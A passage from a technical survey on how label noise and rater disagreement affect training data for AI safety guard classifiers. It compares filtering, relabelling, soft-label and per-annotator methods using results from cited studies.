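The request to open a grandfather's pill box "without him noticing" shows how this can happen. Suppose three raters label each prompt, the dataset records the majority label, and the guard makes five passes through the data. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| History of the recorded label | Probability of that label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
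|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" by mistake, and the guard never accepts it | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| "Safe", but 80% of all raters would say "unsafe" | 0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| "Safe", but 60% of all raters would say "unsafe" | 0.50, 0.42, 0.37, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| "Safe" by mistake, and the guard memorises it | 0.20, 0.15, 0.30, 0.65, 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
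| "Unsafe", correct but difficult, and the guard learns it late | 0.15, 0.20, 0.40, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The top row shows the mislabelled prompt. Nearly all similar prompts are labelled "unsafe", so the guard learns to predict "unsafe" despite this prompt's "safe" label. The next row shows a contested prompt, which was labelled "safe" because two of its three raters happened to hold the minority view. Panels label about 90% of similar prompts "unsafe", so the guard again learns to predict "unsafe". The two traces are almost the same, although nobody made a mistake in the second case.

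When raters are split more evenly, so that 60% would say "unsafe", the prompt settles in the middle of the map, and a filter that removes only the lowest confidence scores would keep it. The last two rows show that a memorised error and a difficult example can also look alike, even though only deleting the error helps the guard, which needs difficult examples of that kind.

### Confident learning

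*Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method that reduces the problem of memorisation by checking each label with a model that hasn't trained on it. A developer might divide the data into four parts, train a model on three and have it classify the fourth, then repeat until every part has been classified.

Each class also gets its own threshold. The threshold for "unsafe" is the average probability of "unsafe" that the model gives to examples annotators labelled "unsafe". If that average is 0.7, a prompt labelled "safe" counts as a probable error when the model's probability of "unsafe" for it is above 0.7. The developer can count these conflicts for each pair of classes to estimate how often annotators confuse one class with another.

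On contested prompts, the method can remove all of a small minority's labels while keeping those of a larger minority. Suppose 100 similar prompts each have a label from one rater, 80 of them "unsafe" and 20 "safe", and the model gives each prompt a 0.8 probability of being unsafe. With a threshold of 0.7, the method flags all 20 "safe" labels, and a guard trained on the rest gets only "unsafe" labels for these prompts. If the split were 60 to 40 and the model gave a probability of 0.6, the method would flag none of the 40 "safe" labels, because 0.6 is below the threshold.

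*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) tested the method on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled. The errors the method flagged did not match those that people recognised.

### Six filters on Russian text

Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, compared confident learning with cartography on three Russian datasets, none of them about safety. They retrained the classifier after removing the flagged examples, and also after removing the same number of examples at random. The changes in F1 below are in percentage points.

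| Dataset and training examples | Method | Examples removed | F1 compared with all data | F1 compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts, 49,123 | Confident learning | 3.8% | −0.3 | about the same |
| | Cartography | 9.3% | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Acceptable sentences, 8,524 | Confident learning | 18.4% | −3.7 | +1.7 |
| | Cartography | 14.5% | −2.0 | +1.4 |
| Natural language inference, 2,337 | Confident learning | 35.5% | +1.3 | +13.5 |
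| | Cartography | 11.0% | about the same | +5.9 |

Only one of the six filters improved on training with all the data. Five did better than removing examples at random, so the flagged examples were less useful than average, but in most cases the classifier still performed better with them included. The results for the smallest dataset look unstable, since removing a random 11% of it lowered performance by six points.

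Shevchenko and Bruches interpret the 35.5% as a sign of very noisy labels, but a weak classifier would produce a similar figure even if every label were correct. The classifier's F1 on that task was 0.64, which with two classes means it gets roughly a third of the examples wrong.

The filters also removed far more of some classes than others. In the dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, "unacceptable" was the rarer class, but it made up 82% of the examples that confident learning flagged and 94% of those that cartography removed. If unsafe prompts are the rarer class in a guard's training data, a filter could remove many of the examples that are most useful for training it. Among the forum posts, 58% of the labels that confident learning flagged were "sarcasm" or "neutral". Shevchenko and Bruches attribute this to the subjective distinction between the two.

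### When correct labels look wrong

Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets*, reported a negative result for a related filter. The filter measures how far the model's score for the recorded label exceeds its score for the highest-scoring alternative, averaged over training. It found real errors, such as a "negative" label on a review that called a film "damn fine", but it removed many correct labels too. On film reviews, filtering changed accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points in either direction. On sentences labelled for grammar, the recommended threshold made the classifier worse.

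A possible reason is that the grammar data include groups of sentences that share most of their words, such as a dozen about a boy's loud piano playing. Most sentences in that dozen are ungrammatical, but the grammatical ones resemble each other more closely. The model relied on such surface similarities and came to favour "grammatical" for the whole group, so correct "ungrammatical" labels looked like errors.

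Hard negatives in guard data have the same structure. A developer might add a question about how to "kill" a Python process because it shares a word with many violent requests, and a filter might remove it for the same reason. Balanced pairs like those in HaloGuard's data would not necessarily prevent this, because even with equal numbers of each label, the model may favour the label whose prompts are more alike.

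Talukdar and colleagues also flipped labels at random to see how much accuracy a filter could recover. With 40% of the film review labels flipped, removing suspect examples raised accuracy from 82.7% to 84.3%, and reversing their labels raised it to 86.0%. With 20% flipped, either method raised accuracy by only about half a point. Reversing suspect labels works well when they are random errors in a task with two classes, but on a contested prompt it changes a minority vote to match the majority.

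### Which labels a safety filter would remove

Ideally, a study would run a noise filter on safety data with many votes per example and count how many minority votes the filter removed. A dataset of offensive tweets allows a rough version of this test. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) trained five slightly different classifiers on an existing collection of abusive tweets. They used the classifiers to select new tweets in equal numbers from three groups: those on which the classifiers agreed, those on which they split four to one, and those on which they split three to two. Five crowdworkers labelled each of the 10,753 tweets in the final dataset.

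The researchers excluded workers who did badly on tweets with known labels, so carelessness should explain less of the disagreement than usual. When they read the tweets that split the workers three to two, they found missing context, rhetorical questions and anger without a target. In one example, someone proposes setting fire to Fox News and adds "(metaphorically)", and three of the five workers judged the tweet inoffensive.

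Suppose a developer removed every majority label that all five classifiers contradict. The table applies this rule to the published counts.

| Workers' vote | Tweets | Classifiers' majority matches workers' majority | Tweets on which all five classifiers agree | Share of those whose label the filter would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 4,535 | 75% | 2,139 | 7% |
| 4 to 1 | 3,156 | 62% | 1,026 | 21% |
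| 3 to 2 | 3,062 | 55% | 857 | 40% |

The filter would remove 722 labels, nearly half of them from three-to-two votes. Most workers labelled 90% of the removed tweets inoffensive where the classifiers labelled them offensive, so a new classifier trained on the remaining tweets would probably label more tweets offensive. The imbalance in what is removed may be partly because the classifiers learned from a collection labelled to a different standard, and a filter trained on the new tweets might remove a more balanced mix.

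A developer could use human agreement instead and keep only the unanimous tweets. That would discard 74% of the tweets that most workers called offensive, but only half of those that most called inoffensive. The offensive share of the dataset would fall from 31% to 19%, because people agree more readily that something is harmless than that it is offensive.

### SafeLens: filtering by influence

An influence score estimates whether training on one example would help or hurt a model on another example with a trusted label. TracIn, a method that needs little compute, compares the two examples' gradients, which describe how each example would change the model. The score is positive if the examples push the model in the same direction and negative if they push it in opposite directions.

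For instance, a guard might score a group of near-identical prompts at 0.6. An "unsafe" label then pushes the score up with a force of 0.4, and a "safe" label pushes it down with a force of 0.6. In the simplest case, the influence score is the training label's force multiplied by the trusted label's force, with downward forces counted as negative. A training prompt labelled "safe" therefore has an influence score of −0.24 against a trusted prompt labelled "unsafe", whether its label is a mistake or a considered opinion. If the trusted set instead has both labels in the raters' proportions of 60% "unsafe" to 40% "safe", the average is 0.6 × (−0.24) + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0. The filter's treatment of contested examples thus depends on whether the trusted set includes both labels.

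In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a guard for videos. Their data came from SafeWatch, a collection of two million videos, mostly labelled automatically. About 121,000 of the videos are public. They computed each public video's influence on 644 validation videos, and kept the video only if its average influence was positive on validation videos of its own class and not negative on the whole validation set. This left 48,337 videos, about 40% of the public ones.

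Researchers trained the same system on three versions of the data and tested how well it sorted 535 AI-generated videos into six kinds of harm and a safe class.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Macro F1 (average over classes) |
|---|---|---|
| All public videos | 73.9% | 73.6 |
| Random videos, same number and class mix as the filtered set | 73.0% | 70.9 |
| Filtered videos | 76.7% | 75.3 |

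This is good evidence for filtering safety data. The guard improved when trained on less than half of the videos, and the random control rules out the filtered set's size and class mix as the cause.

Nahin and colleagues concede that the filter may have discarded some correctly labelled videos. Two graduate students checked 100 of the videos it kept and agreed well with the labels (kappas of about 0.86). Nobody checked a sample of the roughly 73,000 videos it removed, so we don't know how many of those were mislabelled.

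The filter removed 80% of the videos labelled as violence but only 27% of those labelled as illegal activity. The automatic labels for violence may have been especially poor, or the filter may have removed violent videos that were unlike the 73 in the validation set. The finished guard recognised 94% of violent videos in a separate set of real videos but only 66% of the AI-generated ones. Before this training, the underlying model had recognised 80% of the AI-generated ones. These results would fit the second explanation, but the filter may not be responsible for the drop, because the comparison between filtered and unfiltered data has no breakdown by class.

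### GuardZoo: repairing instead of removing

A developer can also keep suspect examples and relabel them. Mo and colleagues did this for their dataset GuardZoo by asking people to relabel the examples on which three language models had disagreed.

A data company supplied a core team of 20 to 30 annotators, who had to pass an exam first. They worked from written definitions and standard examples, and inspectors checked samples of their work every day. The procedure keeps disputed examples that a filter would have removed.

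But as with DT-Guard's label check, no person sees a disguised attack that fools the models. Using models from different companies reduces this risk only if their weaknesses differ. Checking a few hundred of the unanimous labels by hand would show how often the models make the same mistake.

Each disputed example gets one final set of labels, and Mo and colleagues don't report how often two annotators would have agreed on it. The daily checks and retraining of annotators with high error rates make the labels more consistent, but they can also teach annotators to stop expressing defensible minority views. Gruber and colleagues similarly criticise methods that collect new labels to correct old ones for treating disagreement as error even when it may be meaningful.

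Mo and colleagues didn't train a guard on the old labels for comparison, so their experiments can't show how much the relabelling helped. The experiments do show that consistent labels are not enough for a guard to do well on data from new sources. After training on part of GuardZoo, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 91.3 on unseen examples from the same source datasets. On ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which Mo and colleagues had relabelled in the same way but left out of training, its F1 was 36.9. LLaMA Guard 3's F1 fell from 90.5 to 66.1.

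### Easy training sets and easy tests

The argument for filtering is that wrong labels teach a guard to make wrong judgements, and a smaller, cleaner dataset takes less compute to train on. SafeLens supports both points. Leonardelli and colleagues also provide some evidence for removing contested examples. They trained classifiers on 900 tweets at each level of annotator agreement, half of them offensive. F1 was 0.746 after training on unanimous tweets, 0.734 on tweets with four-to-one votes and 0.639 on tweets with three-to-two votes. Adding the three-to-two tweets to the other two groups lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.745. They also cite an earlier study in which removing examples with low agreement improved classifiers on four of five language tasks.

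However, adding the disputed tweets lowered performance by only 0.004 when the classifier had first trained on a larger collection of abusive tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues also point out that the disputed tweets still carry a useful signal and argue against discarding them.

The main objection to filtering is that it leaves an easy training set. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this by training models on different thirds of a dataset. The table shows accuracy on examples of the same kind.

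| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 91.3% | 89.8% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | – | – |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 92.2% | 90.1% |

On WinoGrande, training on the easiest third of the data gave worse results than training on a random third, and training on the hardest third gave much better results. But WinoGrande's makers had checked its labels rigorously, so its hard examples were mostly worth learning. On the other two datasets, the hardest third did about as well as a random third, which was already nearly as good as the full dataset and so left little room for improvement.

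Examples with high variability were the best choice on all three datasets. The NVIDIA team's rule, which repeats examples that a guard gets right two or three times out of four, selects similar examples. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most variable 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones fixed the problem.

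Filtering the test set can also make a guard look better than it is. In the tweet data, the classifiers' majority verdict matches the workers' majority on 65% of all tweets but on 75% of the tweets the workers labelled unanimously. Keeping only the unanimous tweets would therefore raise the same classifiers' score by ten points and remove every case that people dispute. For this reason, Leonardelli and colleagues want future datasets to include more ambiguous examples, above all in their test sets.

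## Training experiments that keep the disagreement

Upweighting, filtering and relabelling all leave each example with one label. A developer who has several votes on each example can instead keep them all and train a model to predict how people's votes would split. Researchers have mostly tried this on hate speech and toxic comments, because those datasets include individual votes more often than guard datasets do.

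### Hateful or merely offensive

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) compared three ways of training on HateXplain, in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts with an "offensive" majority and 35.5% of those with a "normal" majority.

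On 405 of the 950 disputed test posts (42.6%), the workers split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues argue that these workers drew the line between the two labels in different places and were not simply careless. Their evidence comes from the words that HateXplain's workers highlighted to explain their labels. In 58.2% of the pairs of workers who labelled one of these posts differently, at least half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. The average overlap was about the same as for pairs who chose the same label.

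This means few of these workers can have missed the offending words. But even someone in a hurry who had forgotten the definition of hate speech could easily highlight a slur. The workers may also have been guessing where the instructions put the line between the two categories, which would make the posts underspecified. These 405 disputes don't matter for a guard that blocks both categories. The other 545 do, because in each of them at least one worker considered the post normal.

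All three classifiers started from BERT. The first was trained on majority labels and the second on soft labels, so two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" became targets of 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 workers who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged these outputs to classify a new post. In the table, "boundary posts" are the 405 posts that some workers labelled "hate speech" and others labelled "offensive".

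| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, boundary posts | Confidence in errors on boundary posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 0.648 |
| One output per worker | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 0.495 |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on disputed posts. The model with one output per worker did worse, and nearly all of the loss was on disputed posts with an "offensive" majority, where its accuracy was 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for the model trained on majority labels. The published figures imply that its accuracy was higher on disputed posts with a "normal" majority, at about 71% compared with 57%. Averaging so many outputs seems to have made the model seldom choose "offensive", the middle category.

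Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can recover what the majority vote discards, and that dataset makers should collect labels differently, for example on a graded scale of harm.

### Why the majority label is a poor test

All three models were much less accurate on disputed posts than on unanimous ones. A perfect model would show a similar gap, so the gap does not necessarily mean that training failed.

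Suppose there are only two labels, and a share p of all raters would choose the more popular one. When a panel of three splits two to one, the chance that the two are on the popular side is

3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p.

If people divide 60 to 40 over a post, a model that always gives the more popular answer will match the majority of a split panel only 60% of the time.

Now suppose that p is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across posts. Half of the panels of three will split. A model that always gives the more popular answer will match 94% of the unanimous labels and 69% of the majority labels from split panels, a gap of 25 points. HateXplain differs from this example in that it has three labels and BERT is well short of perfect, but the figures are similar. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts, and the gap was 22 points for the model trained on majority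 labels. So the gap is little evidence that these models are especially bad at disputed posts.

Accuracy also ignores the probabilities that soft labels are supposed to change. A model that gives "hate speech" a probability of 0.95 gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.60. Calibration scores can have the same fault if they rely on majority labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that a common calibration score would mark a model as underconfident for giving an answer a probability of 0.62 when exactly 62% of people had chosen it. A fairer test compares the prediction with the vote shares, or with individual annotators' stable opinions, as the disagreement deconvolution does.

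The fall in confidence is therefore the more relevant result in the HateXplain study. After training on soft labels, average confidence on boundary errors was 0.648, close to the two thirds of votes that the majority label gets when a panel splits. The 0.495 is harder to interpret because averaging 106 outputs probably lowers confidence on clear posts too, so it doesn't show that the model has learned which posts people dispute.

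With three raters, the soft labels are crude, because the target for any label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three people sometimes split over a post that nearly everyone would call hateful, and the model then trains on a target of 0.67 or even 0.33. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that a two-to-one vote may just mean that one worker misread the post.

### How much soft labels add

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training classifiers on soft labels because a classifier already outputs a probability for each class, and its training target should have the same form. This works well when there are many votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports experiments on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images with about 51 votes each. Using vote shares as soft labels gave a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority labels. Training on individual votes in the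 same proportions worked equally well, as expected, because both methods have the same target. With only a few votes per image, individual votes worked better than soft labels.

Claims that soft labels also improve accuracy need more care. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) notes that collecting new votes often corrects the majority label. If 45 of 50 new raters reject an image's old label, a model trained on their votes will improve mainly because the wrong label was corrected.

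Much of the gain in calibration may not require retraining. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested this on comments that five annotators rated for the severity of cyberbullying. The Brier score in the table measures the squared distance between predicted and actual vote shares, so lower is better. Even a perfect model could not score zero, because five votes are only a sample of what people think. The last column shows how much avoidable error each method removed.

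| Method | Brier score | Avoidable error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on majority labels | 0.294 | – |
| Then rescaling the scores, using majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Then rescaling the scores, using vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote shares as well | 0.137 | 70% |

Rescaling with a few parameters adds no new information about individual comments. It works because the training data contains similar comments with different majority labels, so the model's scores already reflect some of the disagreement. Softening the majority labels by a fixed rule, without using the votes, gave 0.167, nearly as good as rescaling with majority labels, so most of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence.

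*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar method that needs several votes per example only for a separate calibration set. This helps guard developers because votes are expensive. They could collect many votes on that set and leave the rest of the training data unchanged.

Vote shares would also improve hard-example mining, which otherwise keeps selecting contested prompts that the guard already scores correctly. The developer can subtract the lowest loss that the votes allow from each prompt's loss, which leaves the KL divergence between the votes and the guard's prediction. If raters split 60 to 40 on a prompt and the guard scores it at 0.6, the divergence is zero. If 98% of raters call a disguised attack unsafe and the guard scores it at 0.1, the divergence is about 2.2. Mining by divergence therefore keeps the difficult example and drops the contested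 one. The method is much less reliable with only three votes per prompt. If a guard correctly scores a prompt at 0.95 but the panel happens to split two to one in favour of "unsafe", the divergence is 0.40 even though the guard's score needs no correction.

### One output per annotator

A soft label records how many people disagreed but not who they were. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained models to predict each annotator's label separately. Their main dataset has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators labelled them for hate speech, giving each post about three labels.

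Davani and colleagues tried 18 separate classifiers, and a single classifier with 18 outputs, one per annotator, that share nearly all of its parameters. Each output learns only from the posts its annotator labelled. All 18 outputs vote on each new post, and the table compares these votes with the majority labels.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
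| 18 separate classifiers | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
| One classifier with 18 outputs | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The shared classifier had the best F1, perhaps because each annotator is more consistent than a majority vote whose voters change from post to post. Two posts with the same insult can get opposite majority labels because different people rated them. But recall fell by almost nine points, which the developer of a guard model may not accept. All the annotators labelled "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" hate speech, but only 44% of the model's outputs did, so the model did not flag it. A developer could catch more such posts by lowering the number of outputs needed to flag one.

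The variance between the outputs for different annotators matched the annotators' disagreement better than ordinary confidence scores did. But a single-output model trained to predict the disagreement directly did about as well, so a developer who only wants to find disputed posts doesn't need one output per annotator.

These results are better than those on HateXplain, probably because there was more data per annotator. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while a HateXplain worker needed only 50 to get an output. Davani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an emotion dataset with 82 annotators. With everyone included, the shared classifier had a higher F1 than the majority-label model on two of six emotions. When they kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the ranges overlapped. A standing team like the 12 Aegis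 annotators would suit this method much better than a large crowd.

When each annotator has labelled only a few examples, a developer can group annotators who tend to agree and train one output per group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this did better than both training on majority labels and training one model per annotator.

### Choosing a jury

Davani and colleagues count every annotator's predicted vote equally. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator decide whose votes count. An operator might ask for a jury of six men and six women, with a third of the seats for Black jurors. The system predicts how each suitable annotator would rate a comment, then draws many juries that fit the description. Each jury's verdict is its members' average rating, and the system reports the median verdict. It also shows how often juries of the same make-up would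 have decided differently.

The training data had 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. The system combines the text with what it has learned about the individual rater and their demographic groups. A standard classifier's predictions were on average 0.90 points away from an individual's rating. Using demographic groups alone reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the individual reduced it to 0.61. This fits the DICES finding that people differ greatly but their demographic group explains little of the difference. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

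Some of the gain must come from learning how strict each annotator is, which is useful but reveals little about which kinds of harm they object to. A careless annotator who gives every comment a zero is also very easy to predict, and the system could put that person on a jury.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 content moderators to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the experiment can't show that the new verdicts were better, because the method assumes there is no correct answer apart from the jury's.

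*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* later compared jury learning with a model that sends each rating through specialised subnetworks. The newer model predicted safety ratings clearly better, did about as well on toxicity, and trained in roughly half the time. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) used a jury-style model to predict whether particular people would remove a comment. Its ROC AUC was 0.84, against 0.74 for a model given only the text. But on the most toxic comments, the predicted differences between groups were only about half as large as the real ones. An operator who gives a group more jury seats may therefore give its views less weight than intended.

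### Guards with a middle category

Guard developers seldom have enough votes for such methods. Several have instead added a category between "safe" and "unsafe".

Human annotators assigned the "Needs Caution" label in the first Aegis dataset, and the defensive and permissive Aegis guards treat that label in opposite ways. Newer guards usually derive the category from disagreement between models.

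Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class marks examples that strict and lenient models label differently. The Qwen Team built it this way partly because human-labelled and synthetic data contained few such examples, but it doesn't give the size of the finished class. The team trained a guard with 4 billion parameters with and without the class. The table shows F1 on prompts, with averages calculated from the published scores.

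| Labels and mode | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Aegis | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Three labels, strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| Three labels, loose mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
| Three labels, better mode on each benchmark | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* emphasises the last row, but on prompts neither mode alone beats the guard with two labels. The whole gain there comes from choosing the better mode for each benchmark. That helps an operator who knows how strict their policy is. But a two-label guard also has a score, and an operator could move its threshold for each benchmark in the same way. The Qwen Team's comparison leaves this out, so it doesn't show that the extra class is worth having. The evidence for its value is a little stronger on chatbots' answers, where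 strict mode alone raised the average from 82.2 to 83.1.

DT-Guard's "borderline" class is based on inconsistent answers from a single language model, GLM-5.1. When the model's label contradicted the original one, Liu and colleagues had it answer three more times and classed the example as borderline if those answers differed. The class has 44,763 examples, or 5.5% of the training data. That share is not an estimate of how common borderline cases are, because the developers aimed for about 5%.

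The procedure also misses many cases on which the model is unsure. If its answers were coin flips, the first would match the original label half the time, and the developers would keep that label without asking again. In the other half of cases, the next three answers would split 75% of the time, so only 37.5% of such examples would end up in the borderline class.

Liu and colleagues tested which training examples should include written reasoning, but they did not test the guard without the borderline class. Average F1 was 0.860 when every borderline example and half of the others included reasoning, 0.840 when a random half of all examples did, and 0.856 when none did. So the class was useful for deciding where to add reasoning, at least in this experiment.

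Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, went further and used five levels for conversations about images. Three existing guards classified each request and answer. Examples that all three classified as safe went into the lowest level, and those that all three classified as unsafe went into the highest. Wang and colleagues assigned each combination of conflicting verdicts to one of the three levels between, based on how often other datasets labelled such examples unsafe. For requests, the share labelled unsafe rose from 2.7% at the lowest level to 55.8% at the middle one and 96.5% at the highest.

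One of the three guards, Qwen3Guard, takes only text as input. If a harmless-looking question accompanies a picture of a bomb, it may label the example "safe" because the picture isn't part of its input. The example would then count as disputed, though anyone who saw both the question and the picture would find it clear.

Human ratings suggest that the levels are roughly right. Five people placed 600 examples on the same scale, and the original level matched their most common choice for 52.5% of the examples and was within one level of it for 83.8%.

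Training with five levels raised average F1 from about 68 to about 78, but much of that gain might come from a difference in training examples. The two-label guard in this comparison learned only from examples on which the three guards had agreed, while the five-level guard also learned from all the disputed ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues had already found that training only on easy examples can hurt a model. A two-label guard trained on all the data would have been a fairer comparison.

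### A guard still has to decide

A finer label lets the operator decide whether the guard allows or blocks a message, a choice that otherwise depends on how the annotators happened to vote. The guard must still do one or the other, so the finer label only delays the choice.

Suppose an operator assigns a loss of 10 to allowing a harmful message and 2 to blocking a harmless one. Let q be the probability that a qualified reviewer would call a message unsafe. The expected loss is 10q for allowing the message and 2(1 − q) for blocking it, so the operator should block it when q is above 1/6. If the operator can also send messages to human review, at a loss of 1 each, the best policy is to allow messages with q below 0.1, block those with q above 0.5 and send the rest to review. A children's app and a forum for crime writers could use the same guard with different losses.

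This only works if each score matches the share of raters who consider the prompt unsafe. A guard that has perfectly learned the majority labels of three-person panels gives a score of 0.1 to prompts that nearly 20% of raters consider unsafe. With a limit of 0.1, the operator would allow all of these prompts without review. Rescaling the scores using a small set of prompts with many votes each would correct this.

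The best threshold also varies a lot between policies. SafeAtlas Guard gives each example a risk score from 0 to 100, and Wang and colleagues used thresholds ranging from 20 on several benchmarks to 65 on OpenAI's. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" would apply the same threshold to every policy.

Review helps most if the guard's mistakes are among the cases where its output is uncertain. In the Gab experiment, the variance between the 18 outputs, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.170 when the model's prediction differed from the majority label and 0.049 when it matched. Some of the mismatches were on disputed posts, where a different panel would have agreed with the model. A few errors had low variance, so reviewers who were sent only high-variance posts would never see them.

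### Votes and written policies

A company may also object that raters shouldn't override its policy. Suppose the policy clearly forbids helping someone to open a relative's pill box in secret, but 40% of raters miss the words "without him noticing". A soft label of 0.6 would train the guard to be less confident in the correct answer. The objection is right for mislabelled and difficult examples, because vote shares reflect mistakes as well as opinions. More votes don't help if most raters make the same mistake or apply a different standard. For instance, a guard trained on the DICES crowd's votes would have learned a different standard from the experts'.

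The objection is weaker when the policy leaves a case open. Someone has to make a judgement, and a majority label reflects the views of whoever was on the panel. If the raters were applying the policy rather than giving their own opinions, a split vote is a reason for the policy's owner to review the case. Once the owner has written a rule, the label it gives should replace the vote share as the training target.

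Jury learning also has this problem, because an operator who can choose the jurors can often determine the verdict. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. An operator could use this to check how much a decision depends on the choice of jurors or, less honestly, to find a jury that gives the verdict they want.

A developer could also give one guard separate outputs for blocking and for review. The blocking output would be trained on labels from the people responsible for the policy. The other outputs would be trained on the raters' labels, and the operator would use them only to pick cases for review. SafeAtlas Guard already has a similar structure, with a main risk score and separate outputs that imitate the three guards that labelled its data. In the largest version, these outputs match the guards' verdicts 81% to 90% of the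 time, but they predict models' verdicts rather than people's.
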